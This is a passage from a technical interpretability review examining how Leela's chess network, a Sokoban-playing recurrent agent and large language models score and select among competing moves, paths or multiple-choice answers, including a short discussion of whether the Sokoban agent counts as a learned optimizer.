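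Leela found the right first move in slightly more than half of the puzzles. Its predicted chance of winning was about 40% in the mates it solved and about 30% in the mates it missed. Longer mates should be harder for someone who calculates moves one by one, but Leela solved them at least as often as shorter ones, and perhaps more often. Its predictions also depended on material, and fell to about zero when White was far behind, even in puzzles it solved. p.b. concluded that Leela mostly recognises patterns that suggest an attack, without working out the winning line.

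Jenner replied that these puzzles were probably so hard that many of Leela's correct first moves were lucky guesses. A network can favor a winning move without representing why it wins. His own study had discarded puzzles that a much weaker network could solve, so that a correct answer was evidence that Leela had detected something non-obvious. He predicted that Leela would be less confident on p.b.'s puzzles and would often get the later moves wrong after finding the first.

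p.b. had considered such a filter but expected people to object that it picks out puzzles networks are bad at. p.b. conceded that the results also fit a mixture, in which pattern recognition does most of the work and look-ahead occasionally helps, and said that the two of them did not disagree much. Jenner thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. They still differed on whether the test had ruled out a substantial role for calculation.

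The value head can also be wrong, which is a weakness in the prediction that neither of them relied on. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that nothing in AlphaZero's training loss makes the policy and the value agree. They trained AlphaZero on small games with known solutions, such as tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. In many tic-tac-toe positions, the policy head picked a winning move while the value head predicted a loss. The value errors were largest in positions that rarely or never came up in training, and composed chess puzzles are also unusual positions.

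Grupen and colleagues measured the disagreement by converting the values of the positions after each move into probabilities with a softmax, then comparing these with the probabilities from AlphaZero's search. This measure overstates the disagreement because values only range from −1 to 1. If a position has one winning move and four losing ones, the softmax would give the winning move only 65% even with a perfect value head, while the search might give it nearly 100%. The individual contradictions they found don't depend on this measure.

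The gap is much larger than the one between p.b.'s 40% and 30% in puzzles closer to the kind Jenner had in mind. Sandmann and colleagues used puzzles from real games in which a weaker network gives the right first move a probability below 5%. Leela's predicted chance of winning averaged 63.0% in puzzles it solved, and 21.6% in puzzles where it preferred the right move partway through its layers but ended up choosing another. This fits Jenner's reply, although the solved puzzles may also look more promising for other reasons.

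### Correct moves that disappear in later layers

Sandmann and colleagues used the *logit lens* to find which moves Leela rates highest partway through a forward pass. They set the outputs of all layers after a chosen one to zero, kept those layers' rescaling steps, and fed the result to the policy head. This gave a probability for every legal move at the input and after each of the 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14.

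The policy head was trained only on the last layer's output, so the distributions it produces from earlier layers could have been meaningless. To check, Sandmann and colleagues played chess with each layer's distribution. Playing strength rose with depth, from 351 Elo at the input to 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. In ordinary positions, however, the ranking of moves stays almost unrelated to the final ranking until about layer 12.

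Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* if some layer ranks the right move first but the final output does not. The full network solves 88.6% of 10,000 ordinary test puzzles, and their figures imply that it forgets about 450 of the 10,000. Several other Leela networks also forget puzzles. For closer study, they gathered 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones from a much larger collection.

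In one forgotten puzzle, the player can sacrifice the queen by capturing on f1 and then force mate on the next move. Leela gives this capture a probability of 88% after layer 12, 31% after layer 13 and only 5.8% in the final output. The final output favors retreating the queen to c8, which loses.

That example is more dramatic than most, as the medians in the first two rows of this table show. The last two rows are averages.

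| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Right move's probability after layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Right move's final probability | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Predicted chance of winning before the right move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Predicted chance of winning after the right move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

The definitions sort the puzzles by the final answer, which partly guarantees that the last layer looks harmful in one column and helpful in the other.

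A correct move that ranks first in an early layer is weak evidence that the network solved the puzzle. The queen capture on f1 already ranked first after layer 0, with 46%. Early layers tend to favour captures, and 77.9% of the correct moves in the forgotten set are captures, so a crude preference for captures could rank many of these moves first.

The right move still leads after layer 13 in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and after the attention part of the last layer in 63.4%. In that 63.4%, the right move loses its lead in the last feed-forward layer.

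### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

To test whether Leela forgets these moves because its look-ahead fails, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on the forgotten puzzles. They found similar patterns with somewhat smaller effects. Patching the destination square of the player's second move (the third move of the line) lowered the log-odds of the right first move much more than patching most other squares did. A probe identified that later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

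In the example, cutting the single connection in head L12H12 that links this square to the first move's destination reduced the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting this connection had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together.

This shows that look-ahead contributes to the right move's remaining probability. Sandmann and colleagues then tested how often look-ahead had put the right move in the lead, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move led after layer 13. Cutting the connection removed the move from the lead in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the others instead. Also cutting a similar connection in another head raised the 29.9% to 44.4%. Both of these figures are lower bounds on how often look-ahead had put the move in the lead, because the information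 can take other routes. The network's look-ahead therefore seems to work in many forgotten puzzles, but some of the right moves may have led for simpler reasons.

### A ranking that takes separate passes

Sandmann and colleagues also tested whether Leela's value head rated the right move above the one Leela chose. They played the right move on the board and ran the network on the resulting position, then did the same with Leela's choice. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gave the player a better chance of winning after the right move.

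This ranking takes two forward passes, both separate from the one in which Leela chose its move. During that choice, the network's only input is the puzzle position, so it doesn't have the value it would output for the position after the queen takes on f1. In that puzzle, the value head gives the player a 1.4% chance of winning before the move, 99.8% after the queen capture, and at most 0.3% after any other legal move. An outside program that compared these values would play the capture.

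Leela's developers use such a program to test their value heads. According to Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024), the program is typically about 150 Elo stronger on puzzles than the policy head's first choice. The program might not solve 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, since that figure comes from comparing only two moves and the value head might overrate a third move.

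The 97.0% is also less surprising than it sounds. Sandmann and colleagues kept only those forgotten puzzles in which Leela gives each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the earlier moves have been played. They did this to ensure that Leela can follow the winning line, but it also favours puzzles in which Leela should rate the position after the first move as winning. The sacrifice has already been played in that position, so the network doesn't have to find it.

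In the forgotten puzzles, the policy head misses the winning move, and the value head on average rates a draw as the most likely result and a loss as more likely than a win, so the two heads' outputs for the same position don't contradict each other.

The value head's estimate is not the maximum of the values that the network gives to the positions after each move. If it were, its average in forgotten puzzles would be at least 75.6%, the average value after the right move, but it is only 21.6%. Sandmann and colleagues compared this with the average of those values weighted by the policy head's probabilities, which is 23.0%. More than half of that 23.0% comes from the right move, which has an average probability of 16.9%.

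The close match doesn't show that the network computes a weighted average within one pass. In the f1 puzzle, such an average would be about 6%, well above the value head's 1.4%. The same features may make both heads' outputs pessimistic without either head rating the moves one by one.

Both heads seem to make the same mistake here. The value head learned to predict the results of play with search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training, it spent 93.1% of its visits on the right move, so an accurate forecast for such play would be roughly 70% or more, even using the value head's own estimates after the move.

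The 97.0% figure therefore shows that the ranking Leela can produce across several passes does not determine its choice within a single pass. Leela may still compare moves within that pass. It could compare internal scores for the queen capture and the retreat, and choose the retreat because its score for the capture is too low.

Search corrects most of these errors by comparing moves outside the network. Leela's search plays the right first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles when limited to 8 positions, and in 97.8% when limited to 800.

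### A preference for safe moves

Sandmann and colleagues think Leela drops the right moves because its late layers favour safe play. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela chooses a quiet move instead. Sacrifices are common in puzzles generally, but in the ordinary test set they occur in 57% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

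They measured the preference directly with terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as the safety of the player's own king. For a term c, a layer's preference is the average change that its moves would bring about:

$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\bigl[c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr]$$

Here, π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, s is the current position and $s_m$ is the position after the move. In 10,000 positions from ordinary computer games, late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. They gave less and less weight to creating threats and exposing the opponent's king.

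To test whether this preference causes the forgetting, they calculated the direction in the activations that most increases it on average over ordinary positions, then pushed the activations the opposite way. The best setting reduced the emphasis on the opponent's threats after layer 13. It raised the share of ordinary puzzles solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly failed. It also recovered 71.7% of the large set of forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose the setting. Random directions helped much less.

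This is good evidence that a general shift towards aggression is enough to restore most of the right moves, but weaker evidence that a preference for safety removed them. Puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks, so making any player more aggressive should help somewhat. The steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, even though these had no earlier success to restore.

Steering might also work by promoting captures and checks, regardless of risk. Sandmann and colleagues found that Stockfish terms that distinguish such moves well tend to be better for steering, but three of the four safety terms work better than this would predict. In the forgotten puzzles recovered by steering at layer 2 instead of layer 13, about three quarters of the right move's gain in log-odds still appeared in the final layer. Early steering therefore seems mainly to weaken the last layer's effect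 on the move.

The same explanation fits the missed mate that Lin and colleagues examined in a different Leela network. They attribute the miss to the network giving too much weight to defence.

The training search strongly favours the right move in these puzzles, so a flawed training target doesn't explain the preference. In 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles, but only 7.3% of the solved ones, the distribution after layer 13 is closer to that target than the final distribution is. A plausible explanation is that the last layer learned adjustments that are right in most positions but wrong for rare sacrifices.

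### What the changing order says about selection

If Leela selected moves by gradual winner-take-all competition, an early leader should usually pull away from the other moves, and the move probabilities should become more concentrated from layer to layer. Sandmann and colleagues found that the concentration stays about the same while the order of the moves changes, so the layers seem to revise the ranking instead of strengthening an early favorite. This counts against a simple competition running through the whole network, though a comparison could still take place in the last few layers, after the scores have changed.

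The right move loses its lead in the last feed-forward layer, which can compare two moves only if information about both is already on the same square. No later step combines the moves until the output softmax. The layer could more simply weaken the signal for a capture that looks risky and, independently, strengthen the signal for a retreat that looks safe. That would change the final order without the network ever comparing the two lines of play.

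The steering result is compatible with this reading. Sandmann and colleagues added the same vector to all 64 squares in every position, so the vector contained no information about which move was best. If adding it can restore the right move, the network must already have a usable signal for that move, and changing how the network weighs attack and defence is often enough to make that move its first choice.

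But the last layers favor some quiet moves over others. In the f1 puzzle, four moves share 79% of the final probability, and Stockfish ranks all four among the five best alternatives to the queen capture. Most other quiet moves stay well below 1%. Leela therefore appears to score the defensive moves sensibly but underrate the sacrifice. A network would choose a retreat whether it compared those scores or left the choice to the softmax.

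Researchers can't distinguish these two possibilities using logit lens probabilities. They would first need the raw logits to see whether the last layer lowers the capture's logit, raises the retreats' logits, or does both.

Researchers could then change the network's internal state before the last layer's attention so that it represents one of the retreats as better, and check whether the last feed-forward layer lowers the capture's logit further. If it does, and responds similarly to retreats that are good for different reasons, the layer is probably comparing moves. If it lowers the capture's logit by the same amount however good the retreats are, it is applying a preference for safety without comparing them. The rook's retreat to d7 would suit this test better than the queen's to c8, because the queen's retreat starts on the same square as the capture.

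## How a Sokoban agent scores competing paths and suppresses all but one

Researchers have found a component that compares the scores of moves in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The network keeps a score for pushing a box in each direction from each square, and the scores on a square suppress one another until one direction is left. Nobody has yet found such a component in Leela, which is a much larger network.

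### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The standard levels measure 10 by 10 squares, including a border of walls, and have four boxes and four targets.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a recurrent agent trained to play Sokoban with an actor-critic method and without a search program or a model of the game's rules. The agent solved 99% of ordinary test levels, and it solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. Bush and colleagues later found that such an agent forms plans internally, building parts of a plan forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

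Researchers initially looked for a comparison between plans but didn't find one. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the agent, with 1.29 million parameters. They defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and selecting the one with the highest value. Their probe for the value of each plan failed, and the thinking time a level needed was unrelated to the number of positions the path-finding algorithm A* had to explore. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

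Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues then studied the same network's weights and found a mechanism that selects between paths (*Interpreting learned search*, 2025, published in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). The mechanism uses scores for single squares and directions, which may be why a probe for the value of a whole plan failed.

### A score for each direction on each square

The network's memory has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers. Each channel is a map of the board with one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 and labelled 59 of them *path channels*. Of these, 20 represent box movements, 10 represent agent movements, and 29 combine several directions.

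In a box-right channel, strong activity on a square means the network plans to push a box to the right from there. If a box has to go three squares right and then two down, a box-right channel is active on the first three squares and a box-down channel on the next two. Several channels can be active on the same square, so one square can hold scores for different directions at once.

Short-term path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term ones cover steps 10 to 50. The long-term channels are useful when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the first box will go right and the second will later go down. The short-term box-right channel suppresses the short-term box-down channel, while a long-term channel holds the later move. After the first push, the suppression ends and the later move passes into the short-term box-down channel. Low activity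 in a short-term channel can therefore mean that the network has postponed a move rather than rejected it.

The path channels predict the agent's moves well. More than 95% of the time, a channel gives a higher score to a square where a box will later move in the channel's direction than to a square where one won't, even for moves 50 steps ahead.

This accuracy shows that the channels track what the agent will do, but it doesn't show that they score the paths it rejects. In a test against the agent's later moves, activity on a rejected path counts as an error. The box channels' activity has an average correlation of only 66% with a prediction based on future moves and the visible board, and Taufeeque and colleagues mention rejected plans as one reason. To find scores for rejected paths, researchers have to look at the channels before the network settles on a plan.

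Many channels are also shifted by a square or so relative to the board, so a box's score may not appear on the box's own square. In some channels, negative numbers mark a planned move. Below, positive activity means activity in favour of a move, after correcting for both the shift and the sign.

### How the scores spread along a path

The network detects the boxes, the targets and the agent, and starts short path segments at each of them. It extends these segments with learned *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies identically at every square. One kind of kernel continues a path in a straight line. For example, if a square is active in the box-right channel, the kernel activates the next square to the right. Another kind adds turns by activating a channel for a different direction.

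The kernels also extend paths backwards from the targets. If pushing a box right from a square would put it on a target, that square becomes active in the box-right channel, followed by the square to its left. The network runs through its layers three times for each move, and each run is called a *tick*. Each application of a kernel reaches only neighbouring squares, so a path grows by a few squares per tick.

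Walls produce negative activity, and the same kernels spread it back along the path that led to the wall. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this on a 20-by-20 level. Working back from the target, the network came to a fork where the path could go straight on or turn. The straight option was stronger only because the straight-line kernels have larger weights than the turning ones, so it suppressed the turn. But it led to a dead end, and negative activity from the wall spread back towards the fork and weakened it. The turn could then become active, and the network found the right path.

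The scores at the fork initially reflected a crude preference for straight lines, and later where the path led. This shift is good evidence that the scores respond to how good an option is, at least to whether it is blocked.

To confirm the cause, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the negative activity near the wall to positive, and the network then planned a path straight through the wall. They repeated this test in 512 levels, at moments when a planned move had lost more than half its activity in a single step next to a square with negative activity. The change prevented the loss in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. They expected a lower figure for the short-term channels, where negative activity also has other functions, including the competition between directions.

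### Inhibition between directions

On any given square, each short-term box channel tends to strengthen itself and weaken the channels for the other directions. By the end of training, the average weight from a channel to itself is about 0.5, and the average weight to a rival is about −0.2. For a rough illustration, ignore the gates and all other inputs, and suppose the scores for pushing down and right are 1.0 and 0.9. After one update they become

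$$0.5 \times 1.0 - 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.32, \qquad 0.5 \times 0.9 - 0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.25$$

The score for moving right has fallen from 90% to 78% of the score for moving down. With these weights, the score for moving right would drop below zero at the fourth update. In the real network, the extension kernels keep adding activity to both paths, and the gates increase the difference between them.

This is mutual inhibition, but the path persists mainly because each tick rebuilds it from the previous tick's outputs. The network doesn't gradually adjust values in its LSTM memory, as an accumulator would. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the forget gate with its average at the start of each move, performance fell by only 2.7%. Doing the same to the stored memory values reduced performance by 21%, and doing it to the layers' outputs left the network unable to solve any levels.

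The long-term channels are not part of this competition. If they were, a plan to push one box right from a square could erase a plan to push another box down from the same square 30 steps later.

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined when this pattern of weights appeared in training, using the measure

$$\frac{\text{self} - \text{cross}}{|\text{self}| + |\text{cross}|}$$

where "self" is the average weight from a channel to itself and "cross" is the average weight between different directions. It rose from −1 to +1 by about 19 million training steps, out of 2 billion. The measure equals +1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, however small they are, so it shows when the signs became right but not when the inhibition became strong. The weights kept growing afterwards. For comparison, the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found that most of the benefit from extra thinking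 time emerged within the first 70 million steps.

This kind of training also seems to produce the mechanism regularly. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points and found path channels and extension kernels in all of them. Most clearly had positive weights within a direction and negative weights between directions, though some of the weights between directions were weaker rather than negative. The evidence from these four networks comes only from their weights, and the test of removing weights used the original network.

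### Two equal paths, tick by tick

To observe the competition, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which the agent can push a box to its target by two equally good paths, either down and then right or right and then down. The table gives times in ticks from the start of the level.

| Tick | Move | What happens in the box-down and box-right channels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | First | Both paths are visible, and down and right are about equally active on the box's square |
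| 3–5 | First and second | The kernels extend both paths from the box and from the target |
| 6 | Second | Down wins on the box's square |
| 7–8 | Third | The kernels finish extending the path, and the losing path goes silent |

The network thus has a score for the rejected path, but only for a few ticks, so a late probe would miss it.

When the down and right paths tie, the agent chooses down because the inhibition is biased in its favor. The box-down channel strengthens itself more than the box-right channel does, so the right path probably needs a somewhat higher score to be chosen.

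The researchers then set the weights connecting the box-down and box-right channels to zero, and both paths stayed active. So the losing path normally becomes inactive because of its connections to the winner, rather than fading by itself. This is the most direct evidence for a learned selector in any of the game-playing networks discussed so far.

The test used one specially built level, and its result concerns the stored plan. It does not show whether, without these connections, the agent would push the box down, push it right or get stuck. Removing the connections on ordinary levels would show how much the agent's play depends on the comparison.

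### Does the agent act on the path channels?

Other experiments do link the path channels to the agent's behaviour. In one, Taufeeque and colleagues cleared what the path channels had stored from earlier moves. The solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because clearing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. The agent therefore relies on plans carried over from earlier moves and stores them mostly in the path channels.

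They also edited the channels to change the agent's next action. The table shows how often this worked in 10,000 situations, alongside results for the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1% |
| Box path channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels only | 53.2% |
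| Activations found by the 2024 box probe | 82.5% |
| Activations found by the 2024 agent probe | 20.7% |

The two highest figures are the weakest evidence about how the agent compares paths, because they come from the next-action channels, which are very close to the output. The box path channels come earlier, so their 86.3% is better evidence that the agent follows the scores. The figure for the agent movement channels is low partly because those channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

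These edits don't show whether the agent switches direction as soon as the rejected direction's score exceeds the chosen direction's, after accounting for the bias.

In the 2024 study, the researchers could hold the network to one of two equally good plans by repeatedly editing its activations. When they forced a worse plan on it and then stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better one. It evidently keeps recomputing its scores, so it can later drop a plan it initially favored.

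### From the plan to the next action

Once the network has a path for the box, it must turn that path into a move for the agent, which involves further selection. The agent pushes a box from behind, so to push it down, the agent must be on the square above. The network therefore copies activity from a box-down channel into an agent-down channel, shifted one square up. Some weights in the copying kernel have the opposite sign, which helps to keep only one of several parallel paths. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which find a path from the agent to the box.

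Four *grid next-action channels*, one per direction, then pick out the move planned for the agent's current square. A signal marking the agent's position raises all four on that square. Each direction's agent path channel lowers the next-action channels for the other directions. If the path channel for down is active on the agent's square, the next-action channels for up, left and right fall, and the one for down stays strongly active. The network then copies the winning signal across the whole board in the *pooled next-action channels*, from which the policy head reads the move.

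The suppression comes from the agent path channels in an earlier stage, so this is closer to feedforward inhibition than to a contest between the next-action channels. The next-action stage could compare two directions if both were active on the agent's square. Often, though, the earlier competition between box directions will already have removed one of them, so the choice between two possible paths for a box mostly happens in the box channels.

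### Are the scores action values?

Taufeeque and colleagues think the path channels resemble a Q-function, which assigns values to actions. Each channel gives a number for moving in one direction from a given square. Targets add positive activity and obstacles add negative activity. The kernels spread both along the path, much as an algorithm might pass rewards back from the end of a plan to its beginning. The inhibition then tends to select the direction with the higher number.

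The comparison to action values is helpful but loose. A true action value depends on the state of the whole board and the agent's four possible moves. The path channels instead hold numbers for pushes from squares that no box has reached yet, and the network handles each box separately. A path's score also emerges as activity moves back and forth along the path, rather than from a single calculation.

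A larger problem is that the scores seem to omit the penalty for each step. In training, the agent gets +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for pushing one off and +10 for finishing the level, and it loses 0.1 for every step. If one path to a target takes 13 pushes and another takes 7, the longer path earns about 0.6 less, even without the extra steps the agent may need to walk around the box. A correct action value for the first push along the longer path should be lower by about 0.6. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the path channels don't encode this difference.

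On boards much larger than those used in training, activity fades as a path grows, and this mostly stops the network from completing the path at all. The fading is therefore a failure to plan rather than a sensible penalty on longer plans.

The scores also reflect preferences that have little to do with reward. Straight paths get more activity than turns, and moving down has an advantage over moving right. Sometimes moving the agent one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape changes which plan wins, for no apparent reason.

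The researchers' descriptions have become somewhat more cautious. *Interpreting learned search* originally had "value function" in its full title. The published version drops the term from the title and abstract, although its discussion still compares the channels to a Q-function. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, their slides for the 2026 conference, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues use the phrase "sort of a value function". That seems about right. The path channels score options in the broad sense, since they distinguish paths that reach a target from paths that are blocked, but they don't measure expected reward accurately enough to rank two paths that both work.

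The network also has an ordinary value head, which might account for the penalty on each step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that it counts the active squares in the path channels, since a longer remaining plan means more penalties. If they are right, removing the inhibition so that two paths stay active should lower the value estimate, because the head would count the squares of both.

### The first path to connect tends to win

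The agent usually takes the shorter path anyway because the kernels extend all paths at about the same speed, so the pieces growing from the box and from the target normally meet sooner on a shorter path. The completed path becomes stronger and suppresses any others still under construction for that box.

Taufeeque and colleagues made the network choose the longer of two paths. They built a level with a 13-square path on the left and a 7-square path on the right. Before the network started, they wrote most of each path into its memory, leaving two squares to reach the target. Both paths reached the target, but the network kept the longer one and deleted the shorter, because the straight-line kernels had given the longer path more activity by the time it arrived.

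The researchers then left three squares to complete on the long path and two on the short one. This time the short path won. The outcome depended on how much of each path remained to be built, not on its total length.

A rule that takes the first path to connect is close to satisficing. The change from two squares to three doesn't rule out such a rule, because it put only the winning path at a disadvantage. Both a satisficer and a network that compares paths would then switch to the other path.

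The first version of the test is better evidence that the network compares paths, since both paths reached the target and the more active one won. But a fixed preference for the left-hand path could produce the same result, so repeating the test on a mirror image of the level would help. Researchers could also let one path connect first and then raise the activity of the unfinished path on the box's square. If the unfinished path can still win, connecting first is only an advantage in the competition. If it never wins, the network is closer to a satisficer that deletes the remaining options once it finds one that works.

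The rule can also make the agent act too early. The 2024 study found this in levels that the agent solves only with extra thinking time. Without that time, the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too soon, often blocking the solution. The agent sometimes gains time by walking in circles before touching a box. Giving it six extra thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of these early circles.

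### Does it meet the definition of explicit comparison?

The Sokoban agent meets the definition of explicit comparison fairly well when it chooses between two directions on the same square. It scores each direction separately, including the one it rejects, and these scores respond to targets and obstacles. Learned inhibition between the channels then selects a direction. Its weights subtract the rival scores from each other, so the result depends on their difference, with a bias towards some directions.

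The causal condition has somewhat weaker support. Removing the inhibition leaves two paths in the plan, and editing the plan changes what the agent does. These results make it very likely that the agent's choice depends on the inhibition, but nobody has reported removing the inhibition and recording the agent's pushes, which would test this directly.

Comparing the paths' scores matters most when two paths develop at about the same speed. When one path connects several ticks before another, timing largely decides the outcome, and inhibition mainly suppresses the slower path.

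### Is the agent a learned optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and say that the network is a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer, and that it shows such systems exist among agents.

*Pacing Outside the Box*, a LessWrong post about the 2024 study, called the agent a mesa-optimizer because it benefited from extra time. A commenter asked how the researchers knew that it used the time to search, since it might instead have been extracting more complex features from the current board, as a deeper network would. The later work on the network's weights answers much of this objection, because it shows the network extending several paths, abandoning blocked ones and keeping one that works.

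Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to represent its objective explicitly, so comparing paths explicitly isn't enough to make this agent one. The agent represents the targets, and its scores distinguish paths that reach them from paths that don't. But its preference for short paths comes from the speed at which paths grow and isn't represented anywhere as a quantity.

One can defend the claim by comparing the agent to breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on. The first route to reach the exit is the shortest, so the algorithm doesn't need to compare lengths, but most computer scientists would still say that it searches for the shortest route. By that standard, the Sokoban agent can still count as searching when its preference is built into the timing. The objective is harder to find, though, because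 a researcher who looked only for a stored number would miss it.

*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an Alignment Forum post about earlier work that led to the Sokoban research, describes a simpler network trained on 9-by-9 mazes and tested on a 33-by-33 one. The network appears to mark dead ends as negative and spread this marking back through the corridors until only the route between the start and the goal is left. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that the range of goals it can pursue is very limited. Its mazes have only one route between any two points, so it never has to choose between routes that work. The Sokoban agent has to make such choices, so it is a better example of a system that selects among plans.

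The Sokoban agent can reasonably be called a learned optimizer in this narrow sense. It looks for ways to get boxes to targets, and the experiment with the 13-square path shows that its internal criterion differs slightly from its training reward. The difference is harmless here because the path that connects first is usually also the shortest.

The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, apparently to save steps. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how it chooses among boxes, or how and when it decides to switch. The inhibition they found works between directions on the same square, so if the agent compares the merits of moving different boxes, it must use some other component.

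## How language models select an answer to a multiple-choice question

A multiple-choice question puts each option at its own place in the model's input, which gives researchers an obvious place to look for a rejected answer's score. But the model has to both decide which answer is right and produce the letter that stands for it, so researchers can easily mistake a component that only handles letters for one that selects the answer.

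### Symbol binding

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) compares two ways of asking a model multiple-choice questions. In the older method, a program runs the model once for each answer, without showing it the others, then compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer's text and picks the most probable answer. A program also makes the comparison for the chess network that predicts action values. In the other method, the prompt lists all the answers with letters, and the model outputs a letter in a single pass.

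Listing the answers works only if the model can connect each one to its letter, an ability that Robinson and colleagues call *symbol binding*. They test it by asking the same question with the answers in every possible order (24 orders for four answers) and calculating the share of orders in which the model picks its most frequent answer. A model that picks the same answer in 18 of the 24 orders scores 75%, while one that always chooses the letter A scores 25%, because each answer appears under A in a quarter of the orders.

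In one question, GPT-3 chose A when A was pizza, and still chose A after pizza and French beans swapped places. On 100 science questions, GPT-2 scored close to 25%. Codex and the largest InstructGPT model, both of which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, scored about twice as high as GPT-3.

Models that are good at matching each answer to its symbol are more accurate when given all the answers together. On the full set of 500 science questions, Codex got 83.0% right when the answers were listed together and at most 65.6% when they were presented separately. GPT-3 did worse with the list, getting 41.4% right compared with 57.4% for separate answers.

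Robinson and colleagues suggest that the list lets a model compare the answers explicitly, but they didn't examine the models' internal computations. Codex's gain could have other causes. For example, the older method penalizes a right answer in unusual wording, because the model assigns that wording a low probability. The reordering test doesn't show that a model compares the answers either, since a model that worked out the answer before reading the list, and then looked for it there, would also pass.

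### Chinchilla's correct-letter heads

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. A version a tenth of that size seemed able to identify some correct answers by their text but not by their letters. It got 32% of questions right when the researchers scored the text of each answer, but only 26%, about chance, when they scored the letters. The full model got 65% right by text and 68% by letter.

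For 128 questions, researchers calculated how much each attention head and feed-forward layer added directly to the correct letter's logit, relative to the average for the four letters. 32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. When the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 components from a run on a different question into a run on the original question, the model usually gave the different question's letter.

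Some of the 32 heads are *correct-letter heads*. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. They probably don't choose the answer, even though they look like selectors. In models like Chinchilla, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The letter B comes before the text of answer B, so the activations at that letter can't contain a score for that answer.

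The keys at the letters seem to represent positions in the list, such as "second item", and to stay the same whichever answer is right. The query at the final token represents the right answer's position. So these heads mostly look up the letter of an answer that the model has already chosen. This description is only partly right. When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, a simplified version of the heads based on this description recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance.

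Lieberum and colleagues mention that a model could also find the letter by elimination. The letter C comes after answers A and B, so its activations could record that both were wrong. An attention head could give more attention to a letter the more wrong answers come before it, and none to letters after the right answer. If C is right, the letters A, B and C would have zero, one and two wrong answers before them, so C would get the most attention and D would get none. One of Chinchilla's heads may do something like this. Elimination would require only a right-or-wrong judgment of each answer, without a graded score.

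The correct-letter heads get their information from *content-gatherer heads*, which attend from the final token to the last words of the right answer. The most influential is head 18 in layer 24. Content-gatherer heads are better candidates for a selector than correct-letter heads, because the model's representation of an answer's last words can contain a score for that answer. Sometimes they split their attention between several answers, which Lieberum and colleagues take as a sign that the model is uncertain.

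A head comparing scores would do this. But the researchers didn't measure whether wrong answers attract attention in proportion to how plausible they are. They also never changed a wrong answer's signal alone, because their patches came from questions with a different right letter and replaced everything at once.

### Where the letter appears

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, looked for the layers that determine the answer letter in versions of Olmo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They gave a model the same question twice, with the right answer under A and then under B. They copied the activations at the final token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time.

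In Olmo, which has 32 layers, copying the activations at layer 24 switched the answer from A to B, and a single attention head accounts for this switch. Attention heads in later layers then raise the chosen letter's logit above the others, while the feed-forward layers raise all four logits by about the same amount.

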